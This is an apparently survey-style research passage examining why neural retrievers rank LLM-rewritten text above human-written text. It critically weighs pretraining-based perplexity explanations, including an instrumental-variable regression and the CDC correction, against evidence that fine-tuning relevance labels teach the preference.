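A puzzle about BERT led to the main experiment on language models. Fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two share all their words. In the training data, 90 per cent of the pairs with such overlap were labelled as implications. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so the better feature was available.

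In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the relative ease of extracting two features explains such choices. They fine-tuned models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 20 datasets. Each dataset paired a target feature, which always gives the right label, with a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. In one dataset, the target feature was a verb that agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious feature and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

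Lovering and colleagues began with training sets of 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. They then mixed in sentences with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent, and recorded the lowest rate at which a model became almost perfect. They measured how hard each feature was to extract by its minimum description length (MDL), a count of bits that is higher for harder features. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' compression score is calculated from the same count.

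The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the less counter-evidence the models needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the counter-evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to learn the target even if no training sentence separated the two.

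Part of this correlation may come from how Lovering and colleagues measured MDL. For the target feature, they trained a model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, which is the same distinction the fine-tuned model later has to learn. But that can't explain the whole correlation, because the target's MDL alone was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.44 for BERT and −0.08 for GPT-2. They also let the whole network change while measuring MDL, so their measure reflects how quickly a pretrained model can learn to use a feature. A probe on frozen vectors might rank the features differently. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link, which would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning.

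*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to that by varying how much text RoBERTa sees in pretraining. The fine-tuning data fit a surface rule and a grammatical rule equally well, so the labels don't favor either rule. RoBERTa learned to represent grammatical features early, but it took far more pretraining before the fine-tuned model used them over surface features. This is good evidence that pretraining affects which feature a fine-tuned model uses, and it shows that more pretraining can make a model less likely to rely on a superficial one.

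The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if a target feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it wasn't. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review". As the target became harder to extract across three tasks, the share of counterexamples needed for GPT-2 to stop following the spurious feature rose from 1 to 5 to 50 per cent. Even when GPT-2 ignored the spurious feature, on most tasks it still did poorly on prompts that had only the target. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training had failed.

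Feature preferences appear even without fine-tuning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts whose examples fit more than one rule and found strong preferences for some features, but reached no conclusion about how pretraining produces them.

### Tests with features of known strength

Researchers can't set a feature's availability exactly in natural text, so Hermann and colleagues generated 3,200 training examples from two hidden features, which they called core and shortcut. In one setting, the core feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would. One network had a shortcut bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the bias was larger in deeper networks.

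Linear models had almost no bias, which agrees with the toy case after long training. Hermann and colleagues also prove, under an approximation, that linear networks are unbiased, but the proof is less informative than the experiment. Under that approximation, a linear network can learn only one pattern, so changing a feature's scale can only stretch or shrink the network's output. Their measure of sensitivity excludes such changes, so it has to be zero. The pattern itself still weights each feature by its squared scale times a quantity that rises with predictivity, the same form as the one-step result. For networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinearity, their theory predicts that when two features are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the one with the larger scale.

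Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in photographs of birds, where the background often predicts the species group. Networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and they recognised the birds better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. The results also held when the researchers trained only the final layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining seemed to make this network better at coping with changes in the background.

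*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) separated the two stages of training more directly by training new classifiers on the representations of already trained networks. An easy and a hard feature predicted the new labels equally well. The classifiers used both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied heavily on the easy one when both were strong. A network can thus learn both features in its first training and still bias models built on it toward the easy one.

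These were small networks, and the result may depend on architecture. In Paren's experiments, transformers coped better with noisy features than simpler networks did, but they struggled to learn complex features even when those predicted the label perfectly. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so the contrast isn't only about architecture. If the same is true of retrievers, which are also transformers, a complex feature such as whether a passage answers a question would be harder for them to learn than a simple property of the passage's style.

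### What the labels alone would teach

None of these experiments used InfoNCE, the loss that trains most retrievers. For that loss, there is an exact result about what an ideal scorer would learn. Suppose one candidate document comes from the distribution of positives, $p_{\text{pos}}(d\mid q)$, and the rest come from the distribution of negatives, $p_{\text{neg}}(d\mid q)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is

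$$P_i = \frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d_i\mid q)\,/\,p_{\text{neg}}(d_i\mid q)}{\sum_j p_{\text{pos}}(d_j\mid q)\,/\,p_{\text{neg}}(d_j\mid q)} .$$

InfoNCE treats each candidate's softmax share as the predicted probability that it is the positive. The loss is lowest when these predictions equal the true probabilities, so the best score is the logarithm of a density ratio, the document's probability among the query's positives divided by its probability among the query's negatives.

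*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, derived this density ratio and noted that it doesn't depend on the number of negatives. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that the loss determines the ratio only up to a constant factor. For a given query, that factor is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

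The formula from Huang and colleagues given earlier splits this ratio into a part for meaning and a part for artifacts. According to their proposition, an artifact that separates positives from negatives of equal meaning must enter the ideal score through the second part.

For example, suppose that among passages with the same meaning, 60 per cent of positives and 40 per cent of negatives are fluent. The artifact part of the score is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ for a fluent passage and $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.405$ for a non-fluent one, a gap of 0.81. In a softmax over one passage of each kind, the fluent one gets a share of 69 per cent, which matches Bayes' rule, $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$. This calculation assumes no temperature scaling. With E5's temperature of 0.01, a difference of only 0.0081 in cosine similarity would produce the same gap.

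The condition about equal meaning is essential because positives can be more fluent than negatives overall even when the ideal scorer gives fluency no bonus. Suppose every positive contains the answer but only a quarter of the negatives do, and that 60 per cent of passages with the answer are fluent, compared with a third of those without it. Overall, 60 per cent of positives and 40 per cent of negatives are again fluent. But among passages with the answer, positives and negatives are equally fluent, so the ideal scorer gives fluency no bonus. A raw difference in perplexity between positives and negatives, such as the one Huang and colleagues report for MS MARCO, doesn't distinguish this case from one where fluency does earn a bonus, and they acknowledge that their condition concerns differences at equal meaning. MS MARCO could well meet that condition, because if two passages gave the same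 answer and an editor marked only the better-written one, the other could become a negative.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining doesn't appear anywhere in this derivation, so an ideal scorer would end with the same preferences whichever backbone it started from.

Because real retrievers have limits, the backbone can affect how they score documents. If training stops early, an available feature may still have more influence than the labels justify. Fluency can affect a dot product only if the document vectors reflect it, and if the backbone already represents fluency, fine-tuning doesn't have to learn that representation. With finite training data, many scorers will fit the labels about equally well, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches.

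A retriever may also begin fine-tuning with a preference already in its weights. If the labels don't support that preference, it fades. In the toy scorer, how fast it fades depends on the feature's scale. Suppose fluency starts with a contribution of 1 but is unrelated to both the label and meaning. With a step size of 0.05 and a scale of 3, each step multiplies the contribution by 0.55, leaving less than 1 per cent after ten steps. At a scale of 1, about 60 per cent would be left. High availability therefore speeds up unlearning as well as learning, as long as the training candidates vary in fluency. If retrievers behave at all like this, a strong preference that survives fine-tuning on half a million queries probably has some support in the labels or concerns a property that hardly varies among the training candidates.

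## The case that retrievers inherit a preference for predictable text

In *Perplexity-Trap*, which also presented the gradient theorem discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues make the fullest argument that source bias comes from pretraining. They start from earlier experiments with matched texts, which first found the bias. They argue that machine rewriting makes text more predictable, and that retrievers score predictable text higher because of their backbone's pretraining.

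### Matched texts

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two existing collections to get texts that differed in source but not in meaning. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test claims to check against them. NQ320K has about 110,000 Wikipedia documents, with questions from Natural Questions. The prompt was only "Please rewrite the following text", followed by the document. Llama 2 never saw the queries, so it couldn't tailor a document to them. In one example, it changed a description of genes that "may occur alternatively at a given site" on a chromosome to "can exist alternatively at a specific location".

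Each rewrite kept its original's relevance labels, which is valid only if the meaning stayed the same. An OpenAI embedding model gave most pairs a cosine similarity above 0.95. Dai and coauthors, with some of their colleagues, also compared 50 pairs per dataset without knowing which text was the rewrite. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant to the query in every SciFact pair and in 98 per cent of the NQ320K pairs. Retrievers also did about equally well when they searched only the human-written texts or only the rewrites. On SciFact, ANCE's NDCG@1 was 38.7 for the human-written texts and 41.0 for the rewrites, while TAS-B's was 52.7 and 50.7.

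These checks rule out large changes in meaning, but not small ones. Embedding similarity is a lenient test because even unrelated documents score high. In the larger Cocktail benchmark described below, matched pairs averaged 0.98 and random pairs 0.71. Even the 0.02 between the matched pairs' average and a perfect score is larger than the differences that can decide a ranking in a retriever such as E5. Searching each version separately can show that a rewrite lost content, but it can't reveal a general preference for machine-written text. If a retriever adds the same bonus to every machine-written text, the bonus doesn't change the ranking when all the texts are machine-written.

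### Relative Δ

To measure the preference, Dai and colleagues put both versions of every document into one collection and ran the queries. They then scored each ranking twice, once counting only the human-written documents as relevant and once counting only the machine-written ones. Relative Δ, the measure behind the bias figures given earlier for six retrievers, compares the two scores:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\,(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}} + \text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}})} \times 100 .$$

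On SciFact, ANCE had an NDCG@1 of 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for machine text. Relative Δ is the difference (−9.4) divided by the mean (20.0), which gives −47.0%, in favour of machine text.

Relative Δ runs from −200 to 200, so −47 is a smaller effect than it sounds. It means that when a relevant document ranked first, it was machine text 62 per cent of the time (74 claims against 46). If ANCE had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. For the other 180 claims, an irrelevant document ranked first.

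Relative Δ also depends on the cut-off. For the same retriever and collection, it is only −14.2 over the top five documents. The two versions of a document often rank close together, and a human text in second place adds nothing to NDCG@1 but gets most of the credit in NDCG@5 that it would get in first place.

These are the values of Relative Δ at the first rank for BM25 and three of the neural retrievers:

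| Retriever | SciFact, Llama 2 | SciFact, ChatGPT | NQ320K, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +23.9 | 0.0 | +16.5 |
| ANCE | −47.0 | −31.4 | −26.9 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −22.1 | −7.1 |
| Contriever | −25.5 | −31.6 | −22.6 |

All three neural retrievers favour machine text, whichever language model wrote it. So does the cross-encoder monoT5 (−67.3 on the Llama 2 version of SciFact). BM25 doesn't share the preference. Dai and colleagues suggest that people's queries resemble human-written documents in wording, which would raise those documents' scores under a method that counts shared words. But according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), word-matching methods vary in which source they favour.

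### Sixteen datasets

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets in areas including finance, medicine and fact-checking, again using rewrites by Llama 2. Across eight neural retrievers, 115 of the 128 retriever–dataset pairs had a negative Relative Δ at the first rank, meaning that the retriever favoured machine text. The retrievers' averages ranged from −25.1 to −36.0. One dataset, NQ-UTD, has 80 questions about events from November 2023 to January 2024, too recent for Llama 2 to have seen the answers in training. All eight retrievers favoured machine text on this dataset too.

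Individual results are much less reliable than the overall pattern. On *Cocktail*'s new rewrites of SciFact, made with a slightly different prompt, ANCE's Relative Δ is −29.6 instead of −47.0, and Contriever's is +1.5 instead of −25.5. On DL19, which has only 43 queries, the fine-tuned RoBERTa retriever's Relative Δ is +11.0 at the first rank in *Cocktail* but −36.3 over the top three in *Perplexity-Trap*.

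*Cocktail* also reports that more accurate neural models have a stronger bias, with a correlation of −0.798 between accuracy and Relative Δ. The averages in its results tables give a weaker correlation, about −0.66 across ten models. In its comparison of four sizes of BERT, the larger models ranked documents more accurately and had more source bias. That fits an explanation based on pretraining, since larger backbones are usually better language models. But larger models can also learn more from the relevance labels, including any artifacts in them.

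### From predictable text to higher scores

Good evidence supports the first premise of Wang and colleagues' argument. Dai and colleagues measured perplexity with BERT and found that the rewrites of SciFact had consistently lower perplexity than the originals. Wang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.4 in log perplexity on three datasets, which means that rewriting lowered perplexity by about a third. This is expected, because language models tend to choose likely words and leave out rare ones.

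The second premise is harder to test because perplexity depends on a text's subject as well as its style. Casual conversation is more predictable than a research paper, so comparing different documents would mix the effect of perplexity with the effect of topic. Wang and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different sampling temperatures. Temperature works as it does in InfoNCE, but applies to word choice. The model nearly always picks its most likely word at a temperature near zero, while higher temperatures allow less likely words, which raises perplexity.

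For each temperature, Wang and colleagues averaged the perplexity of the rewrites and the scores ANCE gave them for relevant queries. The correlation between these averages was below −0.8 on DL19, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS. TAS-B and Contriever showed a similar pattern. This is better evidence than a comparison of human and machine text, because the same model wrote all the rewrites from the same originals.

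A strong correlation between averages can come from a small effect, because averaging removes most of the variation between documents. The correlations Huang and colleagues found across individual query-document pairs were close to zero. There were also only six temperatures, and with six points a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The agreement across three datasets partly makes up for the small number of temperatures.

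Temperature may also affect meaning. For each dataset and temperature, annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals and judged at least 95 per cent equally relevant. But even if all 20 were equally relevant, up to 14 per cent of all rewrites could still differ in relevance (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small variations in meaning are inevitable and could affect a causal estimate.

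### The instrumental-variable regression

To deal with this problem, the study used instrumental variables, a method from economics. An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Here the suspected cause is perplexity, the outcome is the retriever's score, and the instrument is the document's source, meaning whether it is human-written or a rewrite. Every human-written document has a rewrite on the same topic, so source is unrelated to topic, even though perplexity is related to it.

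The calculation has two stages. Let $S$ be 1 for a machine-written document and 0 for a human-written one. The first regression predicts perplexity $P$ from source alone, and the second predicts the score $R$ from that predicted perplexity $\hat P$:

$$P = \beta_1 S + \text{rest}, \qquad R = \beta_2 \hat P + \text{rest} .$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. A negative value means that more predictable text scores higher. Wang and colleagues obtained the following estimates, with those significant at the 5 per cent level in bold:

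| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | **−9.32** | **−1.69** | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | **−28.15** | +2.42 | **−6.42** |
| ANCE | **−0.52** | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | **−0.96** | **−0.48** | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | **−0.05** | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | **−0.69** | **−0.32** | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 estimates are negative and significant, and two are positive but not significant. Their sizes aren't comparable between retrievers, which score on different scales.

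The positive estimates are puzzling because they mean that the machine versions scored lower on average than the human ones. Yet over the top three documents on TREC-COVID, Relative Δ is −48.1 for RoBERTa and −33.6 for ANCE, so both retrievers put machine text first more often. This may be because TREC-COVID has hundreds of relevant documents per query, and the regression averages over all of them, whereas Relative Δ depends on the top three. If rewriting makes scores more variable, machine text could take most of the top places despite a lower average. In that case, the average effect of perplexity wouldn't explain the source bias.

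### What the regression can't separate

The larger problem is with the instrument. Because source has only two values, the two stages reduce to a single fraction:

$$\hat\beta_2 = \frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}} - \bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}} ,$$

where the bars are averages. If machine text scores 0.2 higher and its log perplexity is 0.4 lower, the estimate is $0.2/(-0.4) = -0.5$. Perplexity appears only in the denominator. Since rewriting reliably lowers perplexity, the estimate will be negative whenever machine text scores higher on average, whatever the reason. The significance test mostly tests whether the two sources get different scores.

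Any other property that rewriting changes could take the place of perplexity in the calculation. In *Cocktail*, for example, rewriting shortened the average TREC-COVID document from 198 words to 166, and TAS-B's score gap on that dataset is about 0.14. Dividing that gap by the difference in length instead of perplexity gives an apparent effect of −0.0044 per word, with similar significance. The same data would then seem to show that shortening a document raises its score.

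Rewriting also changes word choice, and only about 60 per cent of the distinct words in a typical NQ320K document appear in its rewrite. Dai and colleagues also found signs that machine-written collections concentrate on fewer topics, which they think makes the texts easier to match to queries. These differences may partly overlap with perplexity but are distinct from it, so a retriever could respond to standard terminology or a clear opening sentence without representing predictability.

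The regression isolates the effect of perplexity only if a text's source affects its score through perplexity alone. Wang and colleagues list this among the properties of their instrument but don't test it, and they couldn't test it with only one two-valued instrument.

The temperature experiment partly answers the objection. All the texts in that comparison are rewrites by Llama 2, so general habits of the model can't explain why scores change with temperature. But temperature changes which words the model chooses, and a rarer word may be both less predictable and a worse match for the query. The range of perplexity is also narrow. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.6, the gap between human and machine text changed by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with a total gap of about 0.4. Even if perplexity affects scores within that range, it may not account for the whole difference between human and machine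 text.

Wang and colleagues repeated the regression with rewrites made at four temperatures and concluded that the estimated effect was stable. Their SCIDOCS figures can be used to check roughly whether perplexity caused the whole score gap. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.6, the perplexity gap shrank by about 7 per cent, from 0.41 to 0.38, while BERT's estimated effect strengthened by about 7 per cent, from −2.29 to −2.46. Multiplying each estimate by its perplexity gap gives a score gap of 0.94 at the lower temperature and 0.93 at the higher one. If perplexity caused the whole score gap, that gap should also have shrunk by about 7 per cent.

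RoBERTa's estimates change by almost exactly the same percentages as BERT's on all three datasets. Such similar responses from two retrievers would be surprising, so Wang and colleagues may have reused one set of scores and updated only the perplexities. In that case, the repeated regressions don't test how temperature affects scores. If they did recompute the scores, the results suggest that most of the gap has another cause.

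A better experiment would separate source from perplexity. People could paraphrase documents in very predictable prose while a language model paraphrased them in unusual wording, with length and the number of words shared with the query held equal. If retrievers favoured the human paraphrases, that would be strong evidence that perplexity, rather than source, drives the preference. Another approach is to measure perplexity inside the retriever, as Xion and Nejdl did in experiments the next section covers.

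### Correcting for perplexity

Wang and colleagues also used their estimate to correct rankings, and they treat the results as further support for their explanation. Their method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), requires no retraining. It takes 128 query-document pairs from the training data, has a language model rewrite the documents, and estimates $\beta_2$ from the scores and perplexities. When the retriever later answers a query, CDC adjusts the scores of its top ten documents:

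$$\tilde R = R - \hat\beta_2 P .$$

With an estimate of −0.5, a human text with a log perplexity of 2.4 gains 1.2 points and a machine text at 2.0 gains 1.0, so the human text gains 0.2 relative to the machine text. Perplexity doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute it in advance and store it with each document's vector.

In the main test, the estimates came from DL19 and the corrections applied to all three datasets. Relative Δ over the top three documents changed as follows:

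| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | −23.68 → +5.90 | −39.58 → −18.40 | −2.85 → +29.19 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | −36.32 → +4.45 | −48.14 → −10.51 | −30.90 → +32.13 |
| ANCE | −21.03 → +34.95 | −33.59 → −1.94 | −1.57 → +26.26 |
| TAS-B | −49.17 → −9.97 | −73.36 → −37.42 | −1.90 → +23.48 |
| Contriever | −21.93 → −5.33 | −62.26 → −31.33 | −6.96 → +1.63 |
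| coCondenser | −18.99 → +9.60 | −67.95 → −45.39 | −5.95 → +1.06 |

CDC moved every result towards human text, but often too little or too much. On TREC-COVID it left much of the bias in place for most retrievers. In five of the 18 cases, the corrected ranking favoured human text more strongly than the original had favoured machine text. One of the five was ANCE on DL19, even though the estimate came from DL19 itself.

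CDC usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and some NDCG scores rose. The main exception was BERT on TREC-COVID, where NDCG@3 fell from 53.72 to 45.88. CDC also transferred fairly well to SciFact documents rewritten by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral. But some retrievers had little or no bias on those texts before correction, and CDC made them prefer human text. On Mistral's rewrites, for example, BERT's preference for human text rose from +0.73 to +13.07.

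### Why a working correction doesn't identify the cause

Some of CDC's success follows from how it works. After the correction, the average score gap between machine and human text in the estimation data is

$$(\bar R_{\text{machine}} - \bar R_{\text{human}}) - \hat\beta_2\,(\bar P_{\text{machine}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}) = 0 ,$$

because $\hat\beta_2$ is the ratio of the two gaps. This holds whatever caused the score gap. A correction based on document length would also bring it to zero.

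Length would probably transfer less well to new collections, because perplexity is a better sign of machine authorship. Researchers already use perplexity to detect machine-written text. CDC may therefore work largely by penalizing text that looks machine-written, which would reduce source bias even if retrievers were responding to something other than perplexity.

The results for TREC-COVID support this reading. The regression on that dataset gave positive estimates for RoBERTa and ANCE, so a correction based on them would have pushed rankings further towards machine text. Correcting with the negative estimates from DL19 greatly reduced both retrievers' bias on TREC-COVID, even though the regression there had shown no sign of the effect being corrected.

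An earlier method reduced the bias without using perplexity at all. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each relevant document whose machine version scored higher than its human version:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha \sum \max\big(0,\; s(q,d_{\text{machine}}) - s(q,d_{\text{human}})\big) .$$

As $\alpha$ increased, two retrievers shifted from preferring machine text to preferring human text. Huang and colleagues argue that mitigation methods like CDC don't explain how retrievers acquire a preference for machine text during training.

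Even if perplexity were the cause, that would not show that the preference came from pretraining. Wang and colleagues call source bias inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models, and argue that these retrievers learned from human text to use perplexity before machine-written text became common. But all six of their retrievers had already been fine-tuned on MS MARCO. If its relevance labels favour predictable passages, the temperature experiment, the regression and CDC could all have given the same results without any preference inherited from pretraining. Only the gradient theorem specifically supports pretraining as the source, and its proof fails.

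### Whether to correct the preference

Wang and colleagues say that not every bias is harmful. Rewritten documents might be more coherent and pleasant to read, so ranking them higher could help users. But authors have less reason to write if machine paraphrases of their work displace the originals in search results. Dai and colleagues add that people could exploit the bias to promote misinformation or manipulate search rankings. Both groups leave the strength of the correction adjustable so that search engine operators can decide how to balance these interests.

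There is little evidence so far that users benefit from this preference. When annotators compared the fluency, coherence and information density of the matched texts, they rated 86 per cent of the SciFact pairs and 90 per cent of the NQ320K pairs as equal. In the remaining pairs, they favoured human text about as often as machine text. If the two versions are equally good, users lose nothing whichever one ranks higher, and the main harm is to whoever wrote the original.

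Wang and colleagues assume that perplexity shouldn't count towards relevance, but accept that the two may be correlated, since a coherent document can be both more predictable and more useful. Their concern, like the earlier one about polished prose, is that a loose sign of quality in human writing may become useless once language models produce it by design. They suggest a threshold below which further drops in perplexity would not affect the ranking.

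CDC has no such threshold, and it acts on perplexity rather than authorship. It lowers the ranking of a plainly written human document relative to a more unusual one, and it does little against machine text deliberately made less predictable. Protecting human authors in search would require evidence of who wrote each document, and perplexity is only suggestive of that.

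## The case that relevance labels teach the preference

If source bias came from the backbone, a retriever should favour machine-generated text before it is trained on any relevance labels. Wang and colleagues could not test this with retrievers already trained on MS MARCO, but Contriever and E5 are also available in versions without that training.

### The same retriever before and after MS MARCO

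Xion and Nejdl took the matched versions of SciFact and NQ320K that Dai and colleagues had made and ran Contriever, E5 and two variants of AugTriever on them. AugTriever is a family of BERT-sized retrievers that learn from queries generated automatically from passages. The figures are Relative Δ at the first rank, where a negative value means a preference for machine text:

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
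|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the eight results split evenly between favouring human and machine text. Afterwards, seven of the eight favour machine text. Three results moved towards human text, all from a very strong initial preference for machine text, so the shift towards machine text isn't quite as consistent as Xion and Nejdl describe. Training seems instead to have replaced whatever preference was there with a new one, usually in favour of machine text.

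Some of the fine-tuned models are also poor retrievers. Adding the human and machine NDCG@1 gives the share of queries with a relevant document in first place. For Hybrid-TQGen+ on SciFact, this share fell from 46 per cent to about 10 per cent, so its −75.9 is based on roughly 20 claims with relevant machine text in first place and 9 with relevant human text. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. E5's share on NQ320K fell from 53 to 25 per cent, although MS MARCO training normally improves retrieval. The released, fully trained E5 is a better guide because its share is 61 per cent, and it favours machine text on both collections (−22.7 and −29.4).

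Contriever is the strongest case. Xion and Nejdl used a public checkpoint for the fine-tuned version, and it ranks better than the unsupervised one on both collections. The SciFact counts are still small. Before fine-tuning, human text came first for 83 claims and machine text for 68. After fine-tuning, human text came first for 72 and machine text for 93. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as either of these more than one time in ten, so the case depends mainly on NQ320K, which shows the same reversal.

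### Training on human text and on its machine-written copy

Xion and Nejdl also fine-tuned the unsupervised retrievers on SciFact and on 30,000 question-passage pairs from NQ320K. They then repeated the training with Llama 2's rewrites in place of the human passages. The questions, labels and starting weights stayed the same, and each retriever searched the collection it had trained on:

| Retriever | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine |
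|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +96.4 | −49.7 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| E5 | +43.7 | −5.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-TQGen+ | +46.4 | +16.1 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-All | +32.6 | −3.6 | −10.2 | −54.8 |

In all eight comparisons, training on machine text moved the preference towards machine text, and for Contriever on NQ320K the change was very large. This is good evidence that fine-tuning data can set the direction of the preference, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

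It is less clear that the retrievers learned a general stylistic preference. NQ320K has about 307,000 training pairs for a collection of about 110,000 documents, so the sampled pairs probably included many of the passages that answer the test questions. A retriever might rank the human version of a passage higher simply because it had seen that version in training.

The experiment also does not explain why training on MS MARCO pushes retrievers towards machine text. People wrote the MS MARCO passages, and training on human-written NQ320K passages has the opposite effect. Xion and Nejdl say they could not explain this difference.

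### Perplexity measured inside the retriever

Perhaps MS MARCO strengthens a preference for predictable text. To test this, Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's pretrained MLM head to each retriever and used it to measure the perplexity of both versions of a relevant passage. They counted an agreement when the lower-perplexity version also scored higher. If perplexity drove the preference, agreement should be well above 50 per cent.

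The share of pairs in which the retriever preferred the version that was more predictable to it stayed near or below 50 per cent throughout. For Contriever on SciFact, the share was 42.2 per cent before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1 per cent after. With about 300 pairs, the margin of error is between five and six points, so the earlier figure is below chance, which means that Contriever tended to prefer the less predictable version before fine-tuning.

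How much this counts against perplexity depends on BERT's head, which was trained on BERT's vectors and may work badly on Contriever's. If the head had rated every machine version as more predictable, the agreement rate would equal the share of pairs in which the machine version scored higher. A rate of 46.1 per cent in a retriever that ranks machine text first more often suggests that the head often rated the human version as more predictable, or that the top-ranked documents aren't typical of all pairs. The test therefore weakens the claim that retrievers reuse BERT's own signal of predictability, but it is weaker evidence on whether they respond to perplexity as another language model would measure it.

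### Counting sources instead of relevant documents

Four retrievers and two collections are a narrow base. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data, Not Model*, a version of the paper whose formula for the ideal score appeared earlier, tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the *Cocktail* datasets. They also replaced Relative Δ, which mixes source preference with accuracy, with a measure that ignores relevance labels. The normalised discounted source ratio (NDSR) is the weighted share of the top $k$ places that go to one source:

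$$\text{NDSR}_c@k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(\text{document } i \text{ is from source } c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)} .$$

The preference is then

$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k = \text{NDSR}_{\text{human}}@k - \text{NDSR}_{\text{machine}}@k ,$$

which runs from −1 (all machine text) to 1 (all human text). The weights for the top five places are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. If machine text takes places 1, 3 and 4, its weights add up to 1.93 and those of human text to 1.02, so ΔNDSR@5 is $(1.02-1.93)/2.95 = -0.31$.

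A small ΔNDSR@5 can reflect a consistent preference. If the human version of every document ranked directly above the other version, human text would take places 1, 3 and 5, and ΔNDSR@5 would be only 0.28.

A positive value doesn't necessarily mean that a retriever favours a human style. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, which introduced the measure, found that word-matching methods such as BM25 favour human documents when people write the queries and machine documents when GPT-4 rephrases them. These methods use no pretraining or labels, and they score documents higher when their wording resembles the query's. An unsupervised neural retriever may partly do the same.

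### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

Five of the 13 retrievers (ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE and the newer DRAGON) learned mainly from relevance labels, either directly or through a teacher model. They favoured machine text in 69 of 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. The three unsupervised retrievers were Contriever, E5 before supervised training, and SimCSE, which learns by matching two slightly different encodings of the same sentence. Their preferences varied with the dataset.

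Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the unsupervised three on MS MARCO with InfoNCE. On MS MARCO itself, Contriever's ΔNDSR@5 went from +0.280 to +0.012, so there it lost a preference for human text without gaining one for machine text. Averages over all 14 datasets, worked out from the published results, show the wider pattern:

| Retriever | Before | After | Datasets that moved towards machine text |
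|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | +0.170 | −0.089 | 13 |
| Contriever | +0.019 | −0.066 | 11 |
| E5 | −0.020 | −0.107 | 10 |

The retrievers' preferences started far apart and finished close together. All eight results that moved away from machine text had favoured it at the start, as had Xion and Nejdl's exceptions. This pattern is roughly what the theory of the ideal InfoNCE score predicts. Unlike some of Xion and Nejdl's models, these retrievers also became much more accurate on MS MARCO, where SimCSE's NDCG@5 rose from 0.245 to 0.630. Training with two other random seeds gave preferences of about the same size.

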